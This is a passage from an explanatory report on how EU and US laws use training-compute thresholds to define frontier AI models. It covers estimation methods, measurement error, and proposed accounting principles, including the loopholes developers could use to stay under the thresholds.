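# Grey areas in compute-based AI regulation, and how far accounting principles can settle them

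## How do laws use training compute to define frontier AI?

Compute-based AI regulation imposes legal duties on AI developers according to how much computation they use to train a model. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws of this type, and a bill in the U.S. Congress would add a federal one. Each law sets a compute threshold, measured in arithmetic operations, and developers of models above it take on extra duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. The American laws call these models "frontier models", while the EU law calls them "general-purpose models with systemic risk".

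Applying these thresholds requires deciding which operations count toward the total and whose model it is, and the laws only partly settle those questions. Several researchers and industry bodies have therefore proposed accounting principles, general statements of what to count and why, to guide cases that no specific rule covers.

### Models, training and the size of the numbers

Each model these laws cover is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. To produce an answer, a computer turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the parameters through a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is a prediction, usually of the next fragment of text.

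Training finds useful values for a model's parameters. The computer compares each prediction with the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of data. The first large run is called pre-training. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning (more training on a smaller, selected set of examples) and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Running a finished model, called inference, also takes computation but doesn't change the parameters.

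Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives the example of NVIDIA's A100, an AI chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, one chip completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

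Current law uses three totals, 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. At full speed, about 530 A100 chips could perform 10^23 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 in a week would take 53,000 chips, and reaching 10^26 would take about 10,000 chips a full year. Real training runs need more chips or more time, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs roughly $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, using a rental price that they describe as optimistic. At the same price, 10^23 FLOP would cost about $70,000. They also report that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, compute would grow tenfold, the gap between the European threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26, in about twenty months.

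### The legal texts

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose ...", so the standard rises as those models improve. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, can contest the classification by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

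Article 51 does not list what counts toward the cumulative amount. The closest thing to a list is in Recital 111, part of the preamble, which courts use to interpret the Act but which creates no duties. The recital covers "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, and its three examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation (using an AI model to produce training data) and fine-tuning.

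The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, not the Act, use 10^23 FLOP as an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with more compute than that normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and its provider then has the lighter duties on documentation and copyright. The guidelines also contain a one-third rule for companies that modify somebody else's model. The Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

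The US threshold is 10^26 operations. It comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to notify the government of models trained with more compute than that. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the number. California was first, with the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53. It became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and has applied since January 2026. New York and Illinois followed with definitions so similar that *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats all three laws as one regulatory template.

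The shared definition describes a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating ...". In both the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, this quantity includes computing power for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". These American lists of what counts are in the binding text, while the European list is in a recital. The American thresholds also count integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers), which the EU's unit leaves out.

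All three states divide developers by size. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer and must publish a basic report on each new model and disclose critical safety incidents. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the laws define as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

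New York adopted this wording after amending an earlier version. The New York State Senate's earlier text required both more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, which developers would calculate from average published cloud prices. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, a model could have passed 10^26 operations and still fallen $30 million short of the cost threshold. The Governor signed that version on 19 December 2025 and signed the amendment that replaced it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Under the Illinois act, large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027,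 and the risk plan and a yearly independent audit become compulsory in January 2028.

There is still no federal statute. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It kept the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million threshold for large developers. Unlike the state laws, it counted a developer as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. The draft would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Forum expects this to affect the three frontier statutes just described the most.

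The draft's frontier provisions have since moved into a separate bill. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the bill on 23 July 2026 (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and it was referred to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

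| Law | Compute line | What the text counts | Size test | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for presumed high-impact capabilities; 10^23 FLOP as an indicator of a general-purpose model | Activities intended to enhance capabilities before deployment (Recital 111) | None | In force; duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Original run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | $500 million annual revenue for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
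| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As California | As California | As California | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As California | As California | As California | Enacted; main duties begin in 2027 and 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | As California | Original run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other substantial modification | $50 million annual revenue for any frontier developer, $500 million for large ones | Discussion draft |
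| FRONTIER Act | As California | As the Great American AI Act | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Bill in the House |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large developer as one that, over the preceding 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A developer is "very large" above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A laboratory with $60 million in sales and $2 billion in AI spending would be large under the bill but not under the state laws. A retailer with $10 billion in sales that trained a single frontier model for $100 million would be large in California but not under the bill.

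Smaller differences in wording may cause more trouble than these. Both federal texts replace the states' "material modifications" with "substantial modification", which they define as "a significant change in how such model is deployed", and they give releasing the model's weights as one example. That definition suits a duty to publish a new report when a product changes, but it fits poorly in a sentence about counting compute, because releasing weights uses no training compute. The bill would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to write criteria for what counts as substantial.

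The laws even define "model" differently. New York's act defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers outputs from inputs, while the Great American AI Act defines it as the set of parameter values. A developer who rewrites the software around a model and leaves the parameters alone still has the same model under the second definition, but this is less clear under New York's. Heim and Koessler observed in 2024 that there was no common distinction between a model and a system, and asked regulators to supply one.

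### The case for compute

Supporters of compute thresholds argue that legislators need a first filter that is easy to apply, and that the alternatives are worse. None of them claims that computing operations are dangerous in themselves. Heim and Koessler make the fullest case, and four of their reasons matter most.

Training compute tracks a model's capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls as training compute increases. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and more people will rely on it, so its failures matter more. Each of these relationships is only approximate, though. Some abilities jump suddenly as loss declines, and a few get worse. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people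 want to misuse it and how well society can absorb an attack. Researchers have called compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

Another advantage of training compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, from the architecture and the planned amount of data, and know the total when training ends. Companies make such estimates anyway, because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips. They can't test a model's capabilities until it is finished or count its users until it is released. A law based on compute can therefore require protection against theft during training. Under the state statutes, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, and New York's text also covers computing power that the developer "intends to use".

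Outsiders can also check compute. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how many a customer used and for how long, without learning the model's design or training data. This is an advantage over capability tests, which may require access to the model's inner details. The advantage is smaller when a developer owns its data centres, because no outside company keeps the records. A record of chip use also does not by itself distinguish training from inference, or an abandoned experiment from the run that produced the final model.

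The fourth reason is cost. Ten times the compute costs about ten times as much, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms and covers companies that can afford the compliance work. This protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $70 million training run would cost $7 million about seven years later. The American revenue and spending tests protect small firms more directly.

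Heim and Koessler add that compute is simple to calculate and hard to game. A developer can tune a model to score badly on a particular test, but with a given training method, using less compute produces a weaker model. They conclude that a threshold should trigger notification, testing and a few precautions, and that the test results should then determine which safeguards a model needs. They compare the threshold to the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create.

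They claim that compute is easy to measure, but earlier in the same paper they admit that no standard method for measuring it exists. They regard the details as unimportant while compute grows fourfold a year. That is fair for the industry as a whole, because a 20 percent disagreement about method amounts to seven weeks of growth at that pace. But if a company's model comes out at 9.5 × 10^25 operations by one method and 1.1 × 10^26 by another, whether the law applies to it depends on the method used.

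They also recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that scaling laws are based on pre-training compute and that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent, with 14 percent the highest share they knew of for a large model. The drafters in Brussels and the American states included post-training as well. That choice has held up better, because developers have since moved far more of their compute into reinforcement learning, but it also means that the total includes the activities that are hardest to delimit.

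### Four kinds of difficulty

Doubts about whether a model is over the compute threshold have different causes and call for different remedies. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, and 10^25 on running an older model to write practice problems for the new one. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 with this synthetic data and 9.5 × 10^25 without it. The developer has a frontier model in California only if the synthetic data counts, and the California definition does not mention synthetic data. This is a *missing rule*, a doubt that exists only because nobody has said how to count something. Accounting principles are meant for cases like this, which a regulator could resolve with one sentence.

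Suppose the regulator writes that sentence and includes synthetic data, but the developer bought the practice problems from a supplier that keeps its computing records secret. Everyone now knows what to count, but nobody outside the supplier knows how much compute it used. This is a *missing fact*. Evidence such as the supplier's logs or a sound estimate from the size of the data set can supply it, but better drafting cannot.

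A *judgement call* is a question that remains unsettled even when the principles are clear and the facts are known. Under Recital 111, whether compute counts depends on whether the activity is intended to enhance a model's capabilities. A developer might train its model to refuse requests for help with weapons and find, as it expected, that the same training makes the model better at following long instructions. Even if the engineers logged every operation and explained their aims honestly, two careful officials could disagree about whether to count the run, because its purpose was mixed.

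In a *proxy error*, the compute count is correct but the model is misclassified, because compute does not match capability or risk. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can raise a model's capabilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. With improvements at the bottom of that range, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26 and remain well below the American threshold. Conversely, a developer with poor data and wasteful methods can use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that is weaker than rivals below the threshold. The EU's rules allow both kinds of error to be corrected, through designation of a capable model below the threshold or rebuttal for a weak one above it. The three state definitions classify a foundation model as a frontier model based on compute alone.

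## How precisely can training compute be measured?

Developers can estimate a model's training compute from its size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The two estimates usually differ by tens of percent, which matters only for models near a threshold.

### Estimating from parameters and data

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter for each token. Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how the error would change with each parameter and with each intermediate result. Each of these two calculations costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter.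 Together the two passes take six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, left attention out of its estimate of training compute because attention typically took less than 10 percent of the total. Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the same text, so the compute it uses per token grows with the length of the text, and leaving it out matters more for long texts.

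In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) tested the shortcut on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. Meta trained the model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. The researchers recommend the detailed calculation when training consists mainly of passages above 100,000 tokens.

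The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the same formula, but only for some large "dense" models, meaning models that use every parameter for every token. According to a footnote, a model is large enough if its parameters significantly outnumber one twelfth of the tokens in its input. Every modern language model meets this condition, because these models have billions of parameters and one twelfth of a 131,000-token input is about 11,000. The paper cited in the footnote, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, instead compares one twelfth of the input tokens with the width of the model's layers, which is typically in the thousands. The Commission's test therefore doesn't show when attention requires a lot of compute.

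The formula also needs adjusting when a developer freezes part of a model, so that training doesn't change those parameters. The computer still passes the error back through the frozen part but skips calculating how to change its parameters, so each frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six. A developer that trains 10 billion parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model and freezes the rest would use about 420 billion operations per token, compared with 600 billion for training the whole model.

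### Estimating from chips and time

The other method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. According to Erben and colleagues, language model training typically reaches 20 to 60 percent. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1.

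Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *EngGPT2* to try both methods on the model of that name, which they built at the Italian technology company Engineering Group. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains 64 sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them. Only about 3 billion of the model's 16 billion parameters are active for any one token. The developers trained it on 2.5 trillion tokens, and pre-training took about 235,000 hours of A100 chip time at an average utilisation of 21 percent.

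| Method | Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, active only | 6 × 3 billion × 2.5 trillion | 4.5 × 10^22 |
| Chips, measured utilisation | 235,000 hours × 3,600 × 312 trillion × 0.21 | 5.5 × 10^22 |
| Chips, utilisation assumed to be 50 percent | As above, with 0.50 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Parameters, all counted | 6 × 16 billion × 2.5 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 |

The first two results differ by 23 percent, partly because of rounding. Ciarfaglia and colleagues also put the active share at 20.27 percent, or about 3.2 billion parameters, which raises the first result to 4.9 × 10^22. The attention computation that the simple formula omits may account for some of the remaining gap. Ciarfaglia and colleagues' total, which includes the later training phases, is 5.7 × 10^22.

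The last two rows contain errors that a developer could easily make, and each raises the estimate above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicator of a general-purpose model. Counting all 16 billion parameters is wrong because most of them are not used to process a given token. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only active parameters, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that estimates compute for a dozen open models, follows the same convention.

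The assumed utilisation is a more common problem. The European Commission supported its 10^23 FLOP indicator with estimates for eight unnamed models, and for two of them it assumed 50 percent utilisation. One of the two is an image generator that took 200,000 hours to train on A100 chips, and the Commission estimates its training compute at about 10^23 FLOP. At EngGPT2's utilisation of 21 percent, the same hours would give 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

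The other is a language model with one billion parameters, trained using 370,000 hours on the newer H100 chip. The Commission puts its training compute at 6.5 × 10^23. By the parameter formula, a model of that size would need 108 trillion training tokens to reach this total, three times the largest data set in the annex. *UberWeb* estimates the training compute of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, a model of the same size trained on 9 trillion tokens, at 5.4 × 10^22, one-twelfth of the Commission's figure.

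Utilisation also varies within a single project. Ciarfaglia and colleagues measured 21 percent in pre-training, 14 percent when they trained on longer texts, 8 percent in the next phase and less than 10 percent in post-training, where the chips spend much of their time generating text in small batches. If the developers had applied the pre-training rate to the 4,000 hours of post-training, they would have overstated that phase's compute by a factor of about 2.6. The phase was too small for this to matter for EngGPT2, but it would matter for a developer that uses much of its compute for reinforcement learning.

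Even a measured utilisation rate normally relies on the same estimate of operations per token as the parameter method. Developers multiply the number of tokens the cluster processes per second by the operations each token should need, based on the model's architecture, then divide by the cluster's peak speed. Multiplying that rate by peak speed and training time gives total tokens times operations per token, which is the parameter method again. A mistake about the architecture would therefore make both totals wrong by the same factor. Counters on the chips would provide a better cross-check, though they also record work that the regulator may not want to count.

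### When the two estimates disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models from the database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The study also cites an earlier finding that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two. If 1.4 is the average of the larger estimate divided by the smaller, at least one pair of estimates must have differed by more than a factor of two, because ratios between 1 and 2 with that average could not have a standard deviation above about 0.5.

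The study proposes that developers report both figures and that regulators compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. The geometric mean suits errors that act as multipliers, because it is above the lower estimate and below the higher one by the same factor. For the average pair, that factor is the square root of 1.4, or about 1.18.

Suppose the parameter method gives 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware method gives 1.23 × 10^25. The first estimate is below the EU's 10^25 threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities, and the second is above it. Their geometric mean is 1.04 × 10^25, which is 4 percent over the threshold, so the presumption would apply.

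Averaging the two estimates settles the case but doesn't make the measurement more accurate. If the developer took its parameter and token counts from careful logs but guessed its utilisation, the average is less accurate than the estimate based on the counts. Averaging also can't correct an error that both estimates share. The most useful part of the proposal is the requirement to report both figures, since a large gap gives the regulator a reason to ask for an explanation.

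The proposal also mistakenly specifies two different ways to average the two estimates, which would matter in a legal text. The main chapters use the geometric mean, but the model guidance in the study's annex uses the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. For estimates of 8.2 × 10^24 and 1.23 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.004 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.84 × 10^24. With a threshold of 10^25, the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk under the main chapters but not under the annex.

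### How much error the rules allow

Erben and colleagues would let developers leave minor activities out of detailed tracking if together they take less than 20 percent of total training compute. The regulator could still ask a developer to count any of them. A developer that tracked 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used almost 1.125 × 10^25 in all, because 9 × 10^24 is 80 percent of that figure. If the tracked total is anywhere between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, the full total could be above or below 10^25.

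In the average pair of estimates, each differs from their geometric mean by 18 percent, which the study rounded up to 20. Its rationale is that any smaller omission is within the estimation error. But estimation errors can raise or lower the total, while leaving activities out can only lower it. The allowance is reasonable for saving paperwork on a model far from the threshold. For a model just below it, the developer would need to estimate the untracked compute anyway, to certify that it is under 20 percent and to know whether the law applies.

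The study argues that thresholds work on the scale of tenfold differences, so mistaking a run of 2 × 10^25 for one of 4 × 10^25 changes little. But both figures are above the EU threshold, so the example doesn't cover the harder case, where an error puts a run on the wrong side of it.

The European Commission's final *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* let providers estimate training compute by any method, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. Providers don't have to make two estimates or take a mean, but they must document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission says it allows this margin partly because compute is hard to estimate before training ends. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but they guide enforcement, which began on 2 August 2026.

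If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the true total is 30 percent higher, it has used 1.04 × 10^25. With a margin of 30 percent in either direction, the true total could be on either side of the threshold for any reported figure from about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25. The annex has no rule for such cases.

Because the margin is a share of the reported figure, it also lets a provider overstate its compute by more than it can understate it. In the earlier example, a provider that reports 1.23 × 10^25 when the true figure is 8.8 × 10^24 is within the margin, but one that reports 8.8 × 10^24 when the true figure is 1.23 × 10^25 is outside it, because the true figure is 40 percent above the reported one. The average gap between the two methods is therefore slightly larger than the understatement the Commission allows.

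Apertus, an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, may already be in this range. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that training on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, while the simple formula gives 6.3 × 10^24. The paper puts the main run at about 6 million chip-hours, excluding failures and downtime, and estimates that a realistic schedule would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports another 1.5 million chip-hours of continued pre-training on the 70-billion-parameter model.

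If the new training used the same average compute per hour as the original training, it added between 1.1 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on which figure for the original hours is right. The total would then be between 7.9 and 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, if the law counts both rounds together. The logs behind the 1.5 million hours omit some training phases and all post-training. If the true total were 30 percent higher than this estimate, the model would exceed 10^25 FLOP.

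The American statutes offer less guidance. California's statute sets neither an estimation method nor a margin of error, so a developer whose two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold has no official way to choose between them. In both Europe and America, the developer supplies the figure, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies as a general weakness of compute thresholds.

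### What counts as one operation

Both formulas depend on conventions about what to count. Chips often multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single instruction. Engineers count this as two operations, and chip makers do the same when they state peak speeds. Counting instructions instead would halve the total.

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". An assignment stores a value in memory, so the definition, read literally, covers every time a number is copied. Neither formula counts these copies. Software counters also omit some arithmetic. The one in *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that try to improve language model training, counts matrix multiplication, convolution and attention but not normalisation, operations on single numbers, or the step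 that updates the parameters. Erben and colleagues consider such small operations negligible, which is a sound engineering judgement but departs from the wording of the Act.

The Commission departs from the wording too, and by a larger amount, by letting providers leave out floating-point operations that repeat earlier calculations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Recalculating all of them repeats the forward pass, so the chips perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The exclusion is sensible because the repeated work adds nothing to the model's capabilities, but a developer that relied on chip counters would have to subtract it.

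A computer can store numbers at a precision of 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed. The Commission and the JRC study both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The study's reason is that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

Counting operations equally at every precision is simple, but the hardware method depends on using the right peak speed. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and about twice as many 8-bit ones. A developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic but entered the 16-bit speed would report about half of its true total. Where one chip runs two models at different precisions, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the lower precision, which may overstate the total. Some chips can skip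 parameters that the developer has set to zero, and in that case Erben and colleagues count only operations on the remaining parameters.

California's "integer or floating-point operations" and the EU's "floating-point operations" produce the same total for most current models, because developers train them in floating-point arithmetic. If a developer moved part of training to integer arithmetic, California would count that part in full, but the EU's definition would exclude it. The Commission's rule on equal counting wouldn't change that, because it concerns the precision of floating-point numbers. Read literally, California's text would also include the integer arithmetic that chips constantly perform to keep track of memory addresses, although no standard estimate counts it.

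In BitNet, a binary network design that Hongyu Wang and colleagues published in 2023, most parameters can take only two values, so the computer can replace multiplication with addition and subtraction. Erben and colleagues suggest that for large models of this type, the coefficient in the parameter formula could fall from 6 to 0.16. They base this on energy use. A multiplication and an addition use 7.66 picojoules in 16-bit arithmetic and 0.20 in BitNet, a ratio of about 38, and 6 divided by 38 is about 0.16.

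The calculation measures energy, but the law counts operations, so an addition that uses a thirty-eighth of the energy still counts as one operation. Weighting operations by energy would also make an 8-bit operation count for less than a 16-bit one, which the study rejects elsewhere. Its footnote also describes the result as BitNet's compute for inference, which needs only a forward pass and so has a standard coefficient of 2. The study itself recommends counting the operations such a network actually performs.

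Counting the operations gives a much higher number. If every multiplication in the forward pass disappears, one addition per parameter remains. BitNet's training kept high-precision numbers for the backward pass, which would still take about four operations per parameter, so the coefficient would be about 5. If multiplication disappeared from the backward pass too, the coefficient would still be 3.

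For a binary network with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, a coefficient of 5 gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. A coefficient of 0.16 gives 6.4 × 10^23, about a sixteenth of the threshold. If the additions in the forward pass use whole numbers, the EU's definition would exclude them and leave 1.6 × 10^25, still above the threshold. If a developer trained such a network entirely in whole numbers, its total under the EU's definition would be zero, and the obligations that come with the threshold would apply only if the Commission designated the model.

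## What do the proposed accounting principles say, and where do they disagree?

Four published schemes set out what belongs in a training compute total. They come from a group of researchers, an industry association, the JRC study and the European Commission's guidelines. Their totals for the same project can differ by more than a factor of four.

Such differences mattered less when the EU drafted the AI Act. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training then made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, so the rules for counting the rest barely affected the total. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation (training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, called the teacher).

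The following invented project includes all of these. A developer trains a large teacher model in-house, uses it to write training text, and pre-trains a smaller model partly on that text. The developer then improves the smaller model with reinforcement learning. This takes computation both to generate many answers, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and to update the parameters based on how those answers scored. The developer also abandons several training runs.

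| Activity | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating parameters | 5 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating answers | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Generating reusable synthetic text | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Training the teacher | 2 × 10^25 |
| Discarded runs | 4 × 10^24 |

Together these activities take 3.42 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the EU threshold of 10^25. Of these, only pre-training and the reinforcement learning updates change the final model's parameters, and they take 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

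### Seven principles for a broad count

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose the broadest count in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They worry mainly that developers will arrange their work to keep compute-heavy steps out of the total. They did not write the principles for any particular law, and they take no position on where a threshold should be. Schreier works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI and funds Casper and Bailey through fellowships.

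In the paper's February 2025 version, the first principle is to count all the compute and technical costs that a developer spends on developing a model. Work that is only indirectly connected to the finished product therefore counts, including preparing data, training a teacher model, and training several candidate models and keeping the best. Multiplications by zero also count, which a chip may carry out even though the result doesn't need them. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model they used as a teacher.

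All six activities in the invented project count under this principle, so the total is 3.42 × 10^25 FLOP. The drawback is that this total includes a lot of computation that added nothing to the final model. The developer also has to decide where a project begins, which is difficult for research that feeds into several models.

The second principle exempts open resources that a developer gets free from others, such as a downloaded model or data set. The amount of compute that went into these may be unknown, and the exemption removes the need to find out. Casper and colleagues add that open resources set a minimum level of capability available to everyone. Purchases and paid queries to another company's model still count.

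A developer could exploit this exemption by publishing a half-finished model, downloading it again and continuing to train it with the compute count reset to zero. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators still count the compute used for anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. A developer could get around a six-month window by waiting seven months, but the delay would probably leave it behind competitors in such a fast-moving field.

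Under the third principle, developers need not count work they do only to reduce risks to society, as long as it doesn't also make the model more capable. Examples include filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data and training a model to refuse criminal requests. Without this exemption, a developer just below a threshold could avoid regulation by doing less safety work. But the exemption also gives developers a reason to label ordinary improvements as safety work, so Casper and colleagues would require a justification that an auditor can check.

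The fourth principle allows reasonable estimates when exact figures are unavailable, such as when a developer queries a model that another company runs. The developer could estimate the compute used from the price it paid and the market price of compute, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset. This allows the count to proceed, although the exact amount of compute remains unknown.

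Suppose the developer had bought its synthetic text from a supplier for $840,000. At Heim and Koessler's rental price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, that would pay for 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the 9 × 10^24 used for pre-training and reinforcement learning gives a total of 1.02 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. But if half the price was the supplier's profit, the text took 6 × 10^23 and the total is 9.6 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Both estimates are reasonable unless the supplier discloses its costs.

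The fifth principle requires developers to produce an itemised report with reasons for each estimate and exemption. A regulator can see from the report where the developer made a choice, but the report doesn't decide any doubtful case. The drawback is the paperwork, which is extensive when the count is broad.

The sixth principle is to set separate thresholds for compute and cost, and to apply the law when a model exceeds either one. A developer could stay below a single compute threshold by using text written by people, which is expensive but takes no compute, or below a single cost threshold by using machine-generated text, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute. New York's original wording required a model to exceed both thresholds, so a developer could have avoided the law by staying below either one.

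A cost threshold also raises accounting questions. Casper and colleagues exclude human labour from their definition of development, yet they argue for a cost threshold on the grounds that human-written data is expensive. Read literally, their definition would count the cost of a data set that a developer buys from an agency, but not the cost of having its own staff write the same data set.

The last principle calls for regular updates to both thresholds and accounting standards, perhaps every three or six months. Updates can cover techniques that didn't exist when the standard was written, but they make planning harder. Erben and colleagues point out in the JRC study that a provider might plan a model around one definition of cumulative compute and find a different one in force when the model is ready for release.

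Casper and colleagues write that the seven principles can resolve much of the ambiguity but that "grey areas will be inevitable". Their main reason is that a company's research projects are never fully separate, so some work will always have an unclear connection to a given model. They leave detailed standards for others to draft.

### Narrower ways of drawing the line

The other three schemes count only part of what a developer spends, and each uses a different test to decide which part.

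The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, published in 2024 by an association of large AI companies, focuses on what ends up in the finished model. The Forum excludes discarded versions because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Like the Commission, it excludes recomputation, the calculations that chips repeat to save memory.

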